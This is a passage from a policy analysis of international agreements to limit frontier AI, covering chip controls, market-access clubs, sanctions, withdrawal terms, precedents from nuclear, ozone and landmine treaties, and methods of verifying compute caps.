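Most AI proposals rely on chips as the club benefit. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants parties to deny outsiders both chips and the equipment to make them, and expects existing stocks to lose value as chips wear out and newer ones overtake them. It would also give members access to the coalition's supervised data centres. This benefit may be easier to restrict to members, because the coalition can quickly end a former member's access to a data centre but would have to physically recover any chips already sold.

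The team argues for a halt to superintelligence, so its confidence in the controls is not independent evidence that they work. It also assumes that the coalition would include China, whereas today's controls are aimed at China and have a mixed record.

American chip controls have limited the number of chips China can use. The UN panel's estimate that the United States has about five times as much leading supercomputer capacity as China is consistent with this, although American companies would probably have spent more in any case. The effect on the best models is much less clear. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) takes the American lead to be around seven months, nearly four years after the United States introduced its main controls. The lead might have been shorter without them, but nobody can observe by how much. Chips also determine how many copies of a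 model a country can run. A Chinese laboratory could therefore be seven months behind in its best model and much further behind in automated research, which may need thousands of copies working at once.

Smuggling reduces the effect by an uncertain amount. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because there are no public records of smuggled chips. Renting data centres abroad is another way around the controls.

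Chinese substitutes for American chips still seem to be in limited supply. If Huawei falls further behind Nvidia in 2027, as in the comparison Anthropic cites, access to American chips should become more valuable to China. But Beijing has been reluctant to approve purchases of Nvidia's H200 even when Washington was willing to consider licences. One explanation is that Chinese leaders would rather accept slower progress now than depend on a supplier that might cut them off. They may also be holding out for better chips. In either case, an American engineer's estimate of the chips' value is a poor guide to what China would concede to get them.

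Chip controls do not directly address the copying of AI models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use for distillation (training their own models on the answers). Anthropic has a commercial interest here, and its figures do not measure how much the Chinese models improved. Still, a laboratory that can learn from a rival's answers needs less computing power to follow it. Companies would have to prevent this by checking their customers, which is difficult when they also want as many customers as possible.

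The ten-state example shows roughly how much evasion a club can tolerate. If access to chips is worth 3 to a state, losing it outweighs the net loss from restraint, 2.5. If the state can replace a fifth of that value through smuggling, rented computers and its own factories, it loses only 2.4 by leaving, so it leaves. The club can tolerate more evasion if the benefit is more valuable or the commitment is less demanding. Chip controls could therefore be enough to secure tests and incident reports from many governments. They seem much less likely to make China accept a limit on automated research if it thought that research would decide which country led the world.

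US export controls on chips currently hardly work as a benefit of membership, because Washington has not said which safety commitments would earn a state better access.

### Access to members' markets

Members could also refuse to buy from outsiders. *International Governance of Civilian AI: A Jurisdictional Certification Approach* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a scheme of this kind. A new international organisation would set minimum standards and certify states, not individual companies. To qualify, a state would need laws that meet the standards and regulators able to apply them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and restrict exports of specialised chips to those states. The proposal follows models from civil aviation, shipping and the rules against money laundering.

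If the organisation certified states, it would not need to inspect every laboratory itself, and a company could not escape the rules by moving to another certified country. A state with a small AI industry and large exports would have a strong reason to pass the necessary laws, so the scheme would work well for the many countries that might otherwise host developers under light regulation.

The ban on goods would be difficult to apply. A customs officer can tell where a chair comes from but not whether its designer used an uncertified model. A ban on AI services would be much easier to apply, because members can identify the company that sells access to a model. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests import bans on such services, partly to stop careless foreign companies from undercutting members' own companies. Buyers could still avoid the ban by downloading a model whose weights were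 public.

How much members lose by excluding models depends on who is outside. Europe could exclude a weak model from a small uncertified state with little effect on its own users. Excluding every American model would take useful tools away from European companies and hospitals, so customers would press governments to certify the United States on easy terms. Like the testing coalition of middle powers, the rule would also not cover a model that a company used only for its own research. Restricting market access is therefore better suited to enforcing rules on products than limits on what laboratories build. Trager and his co-authors limited their proposal to civilian AI, so it would not cover military systems.

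An enforcing body may also be reluctant to penalize a powerful country, as the money-laundering rules that partly inspired the scheme show. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, lists countries with serious failings, and banks treat business with them as risky. Its blacklist has included North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist it despite Ukraine's request. A country's power is not the only factor, since the task force lists countries for weak financial controls, not for invasions. But a body certifying compliance with AI rules would be at least as reluctant to act against the United States.

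### Punishing a leading member

Most proposals describe penalties for outsiders in more detail than penalties for the states that lead the agreement. In a coalition of democracies, the United States would supply most of the chips and models that members could be denied as a penalty. The allies could expel it, but the coalition would then have little to offer its members. Their own restraint also gives the allies little leverage, because few of them have a frontier developer to restrain. Unless Congress or the American courts enforced the limits, the coalition would rely on voluntary American compliance.

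Parties to a UN treaty could refer serious violations to the Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. They could avoid the veto by giving their own conference the power to suspend members, but suspending the United States would mainly reduce its standing and its influence over the rules. It would not slow work at a laboratory in California.

An agreement between the United States and China has a clearer sanction. If either broke a cap on training, the other could resume training too, and would probably want to. This threat meets Barrett's test, since the punisher does not lose by carrying it out, and it requires no vote or court. This is probably the best reason to put both countries in the same agreement, even for people who would prefer a universal one.

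But the threat is weaker the more seriously a government takes the danger. Leaders who thought superintelligence would kill everyone would not want to answer a breach by building it themselves, so they would need another response. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes escalating from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or destroying hardware. This might work against a small state, though with terrible consequences. It could also start a war if used against a nuclear power, which the agreement was supposed to make less likely.

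Finke discusses a less violent method, in which the parties jointly hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can stop development by withholding its key. A leading member would thus accept the sanction before it had a reason to resist. Governments would first have to trust the hardware, and a state worried about sabotage might be very reluctant to let a rival switch off its data centres. Finke does not assume that such a system will be ready. Without it, he expects great powers to face only minor material consequences for a breach and to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

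The risk of damaging their reputation may not be enough to make states comply. The United States left the Paris Agreement, rejoined it and then gave notice that it would leave again, and other countries kept trading with it throughout. Breaching an AI agreement could harm a country's reputation more, because other states would see the breach as a threat to their security. Finke points out that reputation is especially valuable while states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states without it, which might not last.

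### Leaving the agreement

A state that wants to abandon its limits can often leave the agreement legally, so enforcement depends partly on the exit terms. Finke imagines a compute cap signed by China and all NATO members, with a few weaker AI developers outside. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to accept those conditions. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two more years or end it.

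These terms give considerable power to a state that expects to win a race. Such a state could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and resume training when the agreement lapsed. Finke also sees a danger that companies expecting a fixed term to end would spend its last months preparing to expand. He suggests the agreement could name a subset of parties whose consent would be enough to move to the next phase. That would keep a minor party from blocking the others, but the United States and China would both insist on being in the subset.

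Any party could also withdraw early on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke chose this period by imagining that an outsider had bought enough chips to match the leading parties and was starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so a party that gave notice at once could be free to train by the time the outsider was ready. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, about 28 per cent had shorter notice periods.

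The same four months would give the other parties time to prepare their response. This could deter a state from withdrawing, because it would know that its rivals would be ready to resume soon after it did. But a state could prepare in secret before giving notice. Four months would then be too little for the others if they had dismantled their largest clusters, though probably enough if their chips were still under seal.

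MIRI's draft is much stricter. A withdrawing state would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and other assets for building superintelligence. The parties could still act against it afterwards if it tried to build a superintelligence. These terms would make withdrawal far less attractive to a state that complied with them. However, a state determined to race might break the agreement instead, and the strict terms could discourage it from joining.

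Finke's proposal includes a withdrawal clause mainly because he expects some capable states to remain outside the agreement. He would omit the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty without such a clause generally has no right to leave. A fundamental change of circumstances can justify withdrawal, and Finke thinks that an outsider's unexpected rise might qualify. But the parties must not have foreseen the change. Democracies that signed a cap without China could hardly claim that Chinese progress was unforeseen, so they would probably insist on a withdrawal clause before signing.

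## How earlier treaties chose their negotiators and members

In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators took eleven days in Moscow to agree on a ban on most nuclear tests. By the time it took effect in October, more than a hundred other states had signed a text they had not helped to write. The table compares seven such agreements as a rough check on the theory.

| Agreement | Main drafters | Important states outside at first | From formal talks to taking effect | Change in behaviour |
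|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | France, China | 5 years | The drafters stopped testing above ground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | United States, Soviet Union | France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan | About 4½ years | Fewer states built nuclear weapons than governments had feared |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975 | Seven exporting states | China | About 3 years | Exporters dropped some sensitive sales |
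| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | About 60 states | China, India | About 2 years | Parties ended nearly all production of the listed chemicals |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | States already in favour of a ban | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | About 2½ years | Members destroyed more than 50 million mines |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | More than 120 states without nuclear weapons | All nine nuclear-armed states | Nearly 4 years | No nuclear-armed state has disarmed |
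| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | 46 European states, the EU and 11 others | China, India | Not in force four years after talks began | None visible yet |

### Rivals who drafted for everyone else

The eleven days in Moscow followed five years of talks in Geneva, which had stalled over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its territory. Inspections were needed because a small underground test can look like an earthquake. The three governments avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the ban. Fallout dropped sharply, which was most of what the public had asked for, but the arms race continued. After the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests than they had before it, nearly all of them underground.

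France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974. China exploded its first bomb fourteen months after the treaty was signed and tested above ground until 1980. Other states gave up almost nothing by accepting the ban, since they had no bombs to test, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how much the treaty restricted them.

Two clauses of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty are relevant to AI. One let states sign in Washington, London or Moscow, so a government could join even if some of the other parties did not recognise it. East Germany signed in Moscow and Taiwan in Washington. An AI treaty would need a similar arrangement to cover Taiwan's chip factories, although China, which was not involved in 1963, would probably object. The other clause gave each of the treaty's three drafters a veto over amendments. In 1991 the parties met to discuss extending the ban to underground tests,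 and American opposition was enough to block the change.

The same two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts to a committee of eighteen nations in Geneva, with the article on inspection left blank because they had not yet agreed on it. States without nuclear weapons then won some changes, including a right to peaceful nuclear technology, a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament, and an initial term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one. About 190 states eventually joined, though many still resent the unequal obligations.

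In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. There are nine today. South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil. The treaty probably helped keep the number low, but West Germany and Japan also had American protection, which gave them less reason to build a bomb. France and China joined only in 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature. That delay was tolerable because few other countries could make a bomb, but it would be too long to wait for a leading developer to join an AI agreement.

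Both treaties restricted other states more than the states that drafted them. The test ban restricted the drafting states only where they had an alternative, and the 1968 treaty let them keep their nuclear arsenals. An agreement in which the United States and China barred all other countries from frontier training would follow this pattern. The MIRI researchers want the two governments to stop their own developers first, and neither nuclear treaty is a precedent for that.

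The Nuclear Suppliers Group chose its members by what nuclear technology they could sell. In 1974 India tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The next year seven exporters began to meet in secret in London: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. France had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the others wanted it in the group because it exported nuclear equipment. By 1978 the group had fifteen members and had published common guidelines on what to sell and to whom. France dropped a deal to sell Pakistan a plant that could have produced plutonium for weapons, but West Germany went ahead with a large nuclear sale to Brazil.

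The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the closest precedent for Belfield's chip agreement, and it included both the United States and the Soviet Union. They could cooperate because neither wanted more countries to get the bomb. China has no similar interest in an agreement that denies it chips. The group's rules are also only guidelines. In 2008, under pressure from the United States, its members exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

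### Trade limits and a fund

In Montreal in 1987, delegates from about sixty countries negotiated cuts in chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Twenty-four states and the European Community signed on the first day. Rich countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to comply. The Soviet Union won an allowance for factories it was already building.

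The protocol could take effect only when at least eleven states with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. States with most of the market had therefore joined before any non-party faced a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment suggests that a club should start this way. The trade limits came in stages. From 1990, parties had to ban CFC imports from non-parties, and after an amendment they also had to stop exports to non-parties. A further stage covered products containing CFCs, such as air conditioners.

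The negotiators also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 the parties decided that such a ban was not feasible. The ban that Trager et al. propose on goods made with uncertified AI would face the same difficulty.

A non-party was exempt from the trade rules if it could show that it was obeying the limits, so the penalty depended on a state's conduct rather than its membership. A similar exemption would be useful in an AI treaty if politics kept an important chipmaking state from joining.

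China and India still stayed away, because the trade limits could cost them money but did not help them pay for new factories. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It had $160 million for three years, plus up to $80 million more, mainly for China and India if they joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Seven developing and seven developed countries ran the fund, and decisions needed a majority of each group. The fund that Guterres proposed at Bridgetown would pay for access to AI, but nothing announced so far makes the money conditional on accepting a limit.

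Every UN member eventually ratified the Montreal Protocol, and the parties have phased out about 99 per cent of the listed chemicals. Its negotiators had advantages that AI negotiators lack. A handful of companies made most CFCs, and they could earn money from the substitutes. Countries could also replace CFCs without giving up refrigeration, but nobody sells a safe substitute for a more capable AI model.

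### Willing states and absent ones

The campaign against landmines began in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties decided by consensus. In May 1996, after two years of work on mines, they agreed only to tighten some restrictions. That October Canada invited sympathetic states to Ottawa, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return within fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Austria drafted the treaty. Only governments that had endorsed the aim of a ban could take full part in the final talks in Oslo, where the conference could decide by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

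After the Mine Ban Treaty, commercial trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped. The ban was useful without the great powers because each country that cleared its minefields saved lives whatever Russia did. It is weaker where a member faces an armed non-member. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, which all border Russia, gave notice of withdrawal in 2025. AI incident reporting resembles mine clearance in that it would help the states that do it even if others refuse. But states that accepted a cap on training would face rivals not bound by it, as Finland did with mines, and much sooner.

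Even fewer of the essential states took part in negotiating the 2017 nuclear weapons ban. The General Assembly voted to open the talks, and delegates finished the text in about four weeks spread over four months. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, and so did every NATO member except the Netherlands, which cast the only vote against the treaty. More than 70 states have joined. Supporters expect the treaty to work slowly, by making nuclear weapons shameful and discouraging banks from financing them.

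That strategy might work better for AI than for nuclear weapons. Countries don't sell their nuclear arsenals, but Anthropic and OpenAI sell to people and governments in many of the states that would vote for a strict treaty. Those states could at least refuse to buy untested models, though that would not restrict a company's internal research.

### Two processes that run on consensus

The UN has discussed rules for state behaviour in cyberspace since 2004, beginning with a Group of Governmental Experts, a small committee that included the United States, Russia and China. The group took a decade to establish that international law applies to cyberspace, according to *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express by a defence and technology adviser. In 2015 it agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including that states should not attack critical infrastructure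 or emergency response teams, and should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts.

The next group deadlocked in 2017 over self-defence and the laws of war. In 2018 the General Assembly created two rival processes, a Russian-sponsored one open to every UN member and another expert group backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the same eleven norms in 2021. A permanent mechanism has since replaced the open group, and it too is non-binding.

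The column concludes that consensus norms are possible only when the main adversaries take part in the talks. The history supports this only in part, because they also took part in the 2017 talks, which failed. It suggests that changing the membership matters less than people hope when states are not being asked to accept more than they already have. The norms also did little to restrain anyone. In December 2015, the month the General Assembly endorsed them, hackers cut the power to part of Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

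States have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, since 2014, under the same convention that the landmine campaign had left. The talks began after a UN human rights expert raised the subject in 2013, as Renata Dwan recalls in her interview with Goldberg. A review conference failed to open treaty negotiations in December 2021, when Russia and the United States resisted, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Campaigners called the forum a dead end and suggested that willing states go ahead on their own, as they had with mines.

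Five years later the convention's 128 parties agreed only to extend the talks to 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a binding deal in 2026, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries favour binding rules and that the United States, Israel and Russia are among the opponents.

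The delegates were closer on the content than this suggests. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that before the conference, a group of government experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement but left open whether it would be legally binding. Governments may therefore accept a good deal of wording on AI and still refuse to be bound by it.

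It is hard to tell which states refused a new protocol. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a report in The Guardian, describes Russia as delaying the talks from the first day, while American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept. It lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. It says the same of European states generally, but then lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law. These statements could both be true if those three would accept a protocol in principle but preferred a weaker text that year. Governments can leave their positions vague when decisions are made by consensus, because nobody has to vote.

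Antena 3 adds that the forum has produced no new weapons law in thirty years, and that states negotiated the 2008 ban on cluster munitions elsewhere. The first claim is slightly overstated, since the parties adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003, though it did not ban any weapon.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention is the nearest thing to a democracies-first AI treaty. The Council is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU, and its 46 member states held the votes in the drafting committee. According to the explanatory report published with the text (Council of Europe, 2024), eleven other states took part as observers: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. The report says the Council admitted non-European states that shared its values and aims.

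Influence in the talks depended more on size than on the right to vote. Drawing partly on interviews with participants, Hoxtell (2025) finds in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that the European Commission and the United States dominated, although the United States had no vote. The Commission deliberately slowed the talks in 2022 until EU governments had given it a mandate. It also wanted the treaty to fit the AI Act, which was still going through the EU's legislature. Serious negotiation began in the spring of 2023, and the Council of Europe adopted the text in May 2024.

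The United States wanted the treaty to set rules for governments' own use of AI but leave countries as much freedom as possible over private companies, because Congress had not decided how to regulate them. Canada, Japan and Britain supported this position. The Commission and many EU governments could accept it because the AI Act would bind companies in Europe whatever the treaty contained, and they cared more about getting many signatures. Democracies with broadly similar values still settled on weak obligations, mainly because the largest of them had no domestic law to build on. Amodei's coalition would have the same difficulty unless Congress legislated first.

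The Council of Europe text applies fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other private companies, each party has to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, but can choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to private companies, the EU will rely on the AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

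The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls this a blanket exemption. Such activities are still expected to respect international human rights law, but that law already binds the states.

The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion is less well known but may matter more for frontier AI. The convention might cover a test in which an agent reached private health records, but it probably would not cover a company that used AI to build a more powerful model without harming anyone in the process.

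The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories to the Council of Europe convention. Fifteen are Council members, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The rest are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Six other non-European states that helped to draft the convention have not signed it.

The convention takes effect at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council member states. The EU ratified it in May 2026 and was still the only signatory to have done so in September, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Even if four more had ratified by the end of September, the convention could not have taken effect before January 2027. Portfolio cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's view that governments gain reputation by signing, while the treaty's institutions have yet to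 start work. Some governments may also hesitate to ratify because a conference of the parties would interpret the text and monitor how they implement it.

States that did not help draft the convention can join only by invitation, after it takes effect and if every party agrees. One party could therefore keep China out permanently. Amendments also need every party's acceptance, which is workable for general principles but not for a compute threshold that needs yearly changes.

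### Drafting group and final membership

The number of drafters does not predict how many states join. More than 120 states are parties to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which three governments wrote, while just over 70 have joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which more than 120 states wrote. Membership seems to depend more on what joining states had to give up. Most states could accept the test ban without giving anything up, but many that voted for the 2017 treaty have not ratified it.

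Bringing in states with a great deal to lose was much harder. The Montreal Protocol, which penalised outsiders and provided money for members, brought them in within about five years. France and China took 24 years to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though it already recognised them as nuclear powers. The great powers have not joined the mine ban. A small group can therefore write a treaty that most of the world later accepts, but it would be risky to leave out the United States or China and expect that country to accept the founders' terms later.

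Small groups also agreed quickly partly because they avoided the hardest subject. The test ban left out underground explosions, and the suppliers limited what other countries could buy. None of these agreements made a leading power give up the technology it thought its security depended on.

Nine cases are too few to separate the effect of membership from other differences, such as cheap substitutes for CFCs or American protection for Japan. The way the cases are classified is also doubtful. For example, the Montreal Protocol had few initial signatories but many countries took part in the UN negotiations, so it could count as either a small start or a broad negotiation.

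People also already cite these cases in arguments about AI, and other cases would support different conclusions. Negotiators worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention by consensus for twelve years, with the United States, the Soviet Union and China all taking part. By 2023 its parties had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, so consensus does not always produce a weak treaty. CoCom, a group of Western allies and Japan, restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc for more than forty years, which is better evidence for a coalition of democracies than the Council of Europe's convention.

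Such comparisons rarely include failed proposals. In 1946 the United States offered to put dangerous atomic work everywhere under an international authority and to give up its own bombs once controls were in place. The Soviet Union would not accept inspection while the Americans still had the weapons, and no treaty followed. Yet the plan resembled a ban on superintelligence more closely than any of the agreements in the table.

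## How membership affects verification

An agreement among friendly states might avoid disputes like the Soviet refusal of inspection in 1946. Supporters of a democracies-first coalition can argue that such states are easier to check, because a free press and independent courts expose much of what governments would rather hide, and several democracies already share intelligence. Advocates of including rivals from the start reply that rivals need checking more, so an agreement without China would leave the main danger unmonitored. Both could be right, since the states that are easiest to check may not be the ones that most need it.

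### How likely detection has to be

A state has a reason to comply when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is at least as large as the gain from cheating. If a state gains 10 from cheating and the penalty is 40, a 25 per cent chance of detection is enough. If the penalty is 15, the chance has to be 67 per cent. If the penalty is below 10, even certain detection does not deter cheating.

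Membership affects both the chance of detecting a violation and the penalty for it, so a state can be easier to deter even when it is harder to monitor. Suppose America's allies have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that Washington has let a company break the coalition's rules, but their strongest response would do Washington only 5 units of harm. The expected penalty is then 4, which is too low to deter cheating. In a treaty between the United States and China, each might have only a 40 per cent chance of catching the other. But if the rival would respond by resuming training, and this would do the cheater 40 units of harm, the expected penalty is 16.

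The chance of detection also depends on how long the cheating takes. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each month of noticing a secret project, they will catch a year-long project 72 per cent of the time, but a three-month project only 27 per cent of the time. A penalty of 15 would deter the year-long project but not the three-month one. As better chips and algorithms shorten the work, the parties would need better checks to maintain the same deterrence.

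This simple condition leaves out false alarms. If the parties inspect 200 data centres a year and wrongly suspect 1 per cent of them, they will have two false alarms a year. Allies could probably resolve both informally, but between the United States and China they might end the agreement. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 proposed controls on AI hardware and notes that no published study measures how often power monitoring would misidentify other computing as AI training.

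### What else inspectors learn

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states usually refuse to give inspectors unrestricted access, even when better checks could make an agreement possible. An inspector who can confirm that a military base has no banned weapons can also learn how to attack the base. Inspection has to reveal enough to assure the rival, but not so much that the rival would do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

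Suppose a treaty is worth 5 to the inspecting state, and deterrence requires a 67 per cent chance of detection. Satellites and spies give only a 40 per cent chance. Visits to a few named sites would raise this to 70 per cent and reveal secrets worth 3, while unlimited visits would raise it to 95 per cent and reveal secrets worth 8. The limited visits can support a treaty, but the unlimited ones cannot, because the inspecting state would gain more from using the secrets than from the treaty, and the other state knows this. If the limited visits gave only a 60 per cent chance, there would be no treaty, because that is too low for deterrence.

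Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams while helping his opponents try to overthrow him. So Iraq had a reason to keep inspectors out even when it had no weapons to hide, but American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. Putting the UN in charge does not solve this problem if a powerful member can use the inspectors as spies.

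Friendly states also keep secrets from one another. In the early 1930s, British ministers resisted inspection of their forces partly because it would show the French how little Britain could do to defend them. Coe and Vaynman nevertheless predict that open societies will find arms control easier with each other, because each can learn more about the other without inspections. They leave this prediction for later research to test. It may be less true for AI, since a free press does not give an ally access to a company's training runs.

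In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) are pessimistic about AI agreements, whoever the members are. They compared 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use each one. States almost never reached agreements on technologies that were widely used and whose military and civilian uses were hard to distinguish, because verification needed close inspection, which would have revealed more than states could accept. They expect AI to belong in this group.

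That forecast is about limits on military uses of AI. A cap on training compute would apply to commercial and military models alike, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman mention that between the wars, a ban on making any motorised vehicles would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones, but would have placed a heavy burden on civilians. A training cap would also burden civilians, and it would not solve the secrecy problem, because a data centre may serve a bank, an AI company and an intelligence agency at the same time.

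### Finding the chips

The main proposals differ in how much cooperation they need from the state under inspection. The table compares which states could use each proposal and how ready each one is.

| Check | Who could use it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Any group that includes the main chip suppliers | Feasible soon for new chips |
| Satellite images | Any state, without the target's consent | Works now for large sites |
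| Power records | States whose electricity companies share data | Works now as a rough guide |
| Data-centre inspection | Any group, but only on members' territory | Possible now if members grant access |
| Workload checks | Allies first, rivals later | Simple versions exist, secure ones need research |
| Embedded evaluators | Mainly allies | Companies have only begun to promise access |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any group, most easily democracies | Possible now, with uncertain results |

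A treaty could use a chip registry like the one Belfield proposes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that tracking new chips is feasible because production depends on TSMC and the three companies that make the necessary memory. A coalition of democracies could do most of this tracking without China, but it would miss chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese buyers.

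A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a coded question and times the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, include checks on location, buyers and use among the measures that could be in place within about a year. They designed these measures for American export controls, but think the same measures could later help monitor an international agreement.

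Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. Many of the other 4.5 million probably have an identifiable owner, but about a million could still be unaccounted for.

Satellite images can show large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100-type chips uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs cooling equipment that looks oddly large on a fairly small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but none below. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection if its owner actively hid it.

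Ten thousand hidden H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft, in about three days and 10²⁵ in about a month, but they would need most of a year to reach 10²⁶. Satellites therefore help much more in enforcing a high cap than a low one. Electricity records can help find smaller sites, but a cheating government can order its power companies to withhold or falsify the records.

A coalition without China could still see most of China's large data centres, because satellite imaging does not require China's consent, but it would have to guess what was running inside them.

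Developers can also divide a training run among sites. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, could have looked like 58 separate runs of 10²² operations. Companies have since trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. These models are far smaller than frontier models, so distributed training is a bigger problem for a strict ban than for a high cap.

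### Looking inside data centres

Inspectors could count chips, examine cables and confirm that idle machines are switched off. Ansari considers this possible now, though it takes many people and periodic visits leave gaps. In the MIRI plan, Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first, and they want the United States and China each to be able to verify compliance independently.

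AI also worsens the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe in one respect, because an inspector might be able to copy a model's weights but could not take away a missile. Close allies may accept that risk sooner than rivals would, although allies' companies also compete with each other.

Inspectors still have to learn what the chips are doing. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that an operator who keeps the records could also enter one large job as several small ones, so a brief log gives only weak assurance.

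A more demanding method is to rerun parts of a declared job and compare the results. The operator would save copies of the model during training, along with the data and settings, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the steps. If the results matched and the declared jobs accounted for all the computing the site could do, little capacity would remain for a secret project. The rerun would require a computer that both sides trust not to leak the model.

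The choice of verification equipment also depends on which countries are members. Security features inside American chips might satisfy Japan or Britain, but China would worry that the chips contained a backdoor. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore also consider separate devices that both sides could examine before attaching them to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of each chip. This would produce raw evidence of what the computers had done, which the parties would still have to analyse.

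The technical checks are not yet ready for use between rivals. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade them until research makes substantial progress. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. A coalition of allies could start with weaker tools and improve them. This is an advantage of starting with allies, provided the coalition shares the designs with China early enough for Chinese engineers to look for flaws.

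### People on the inside

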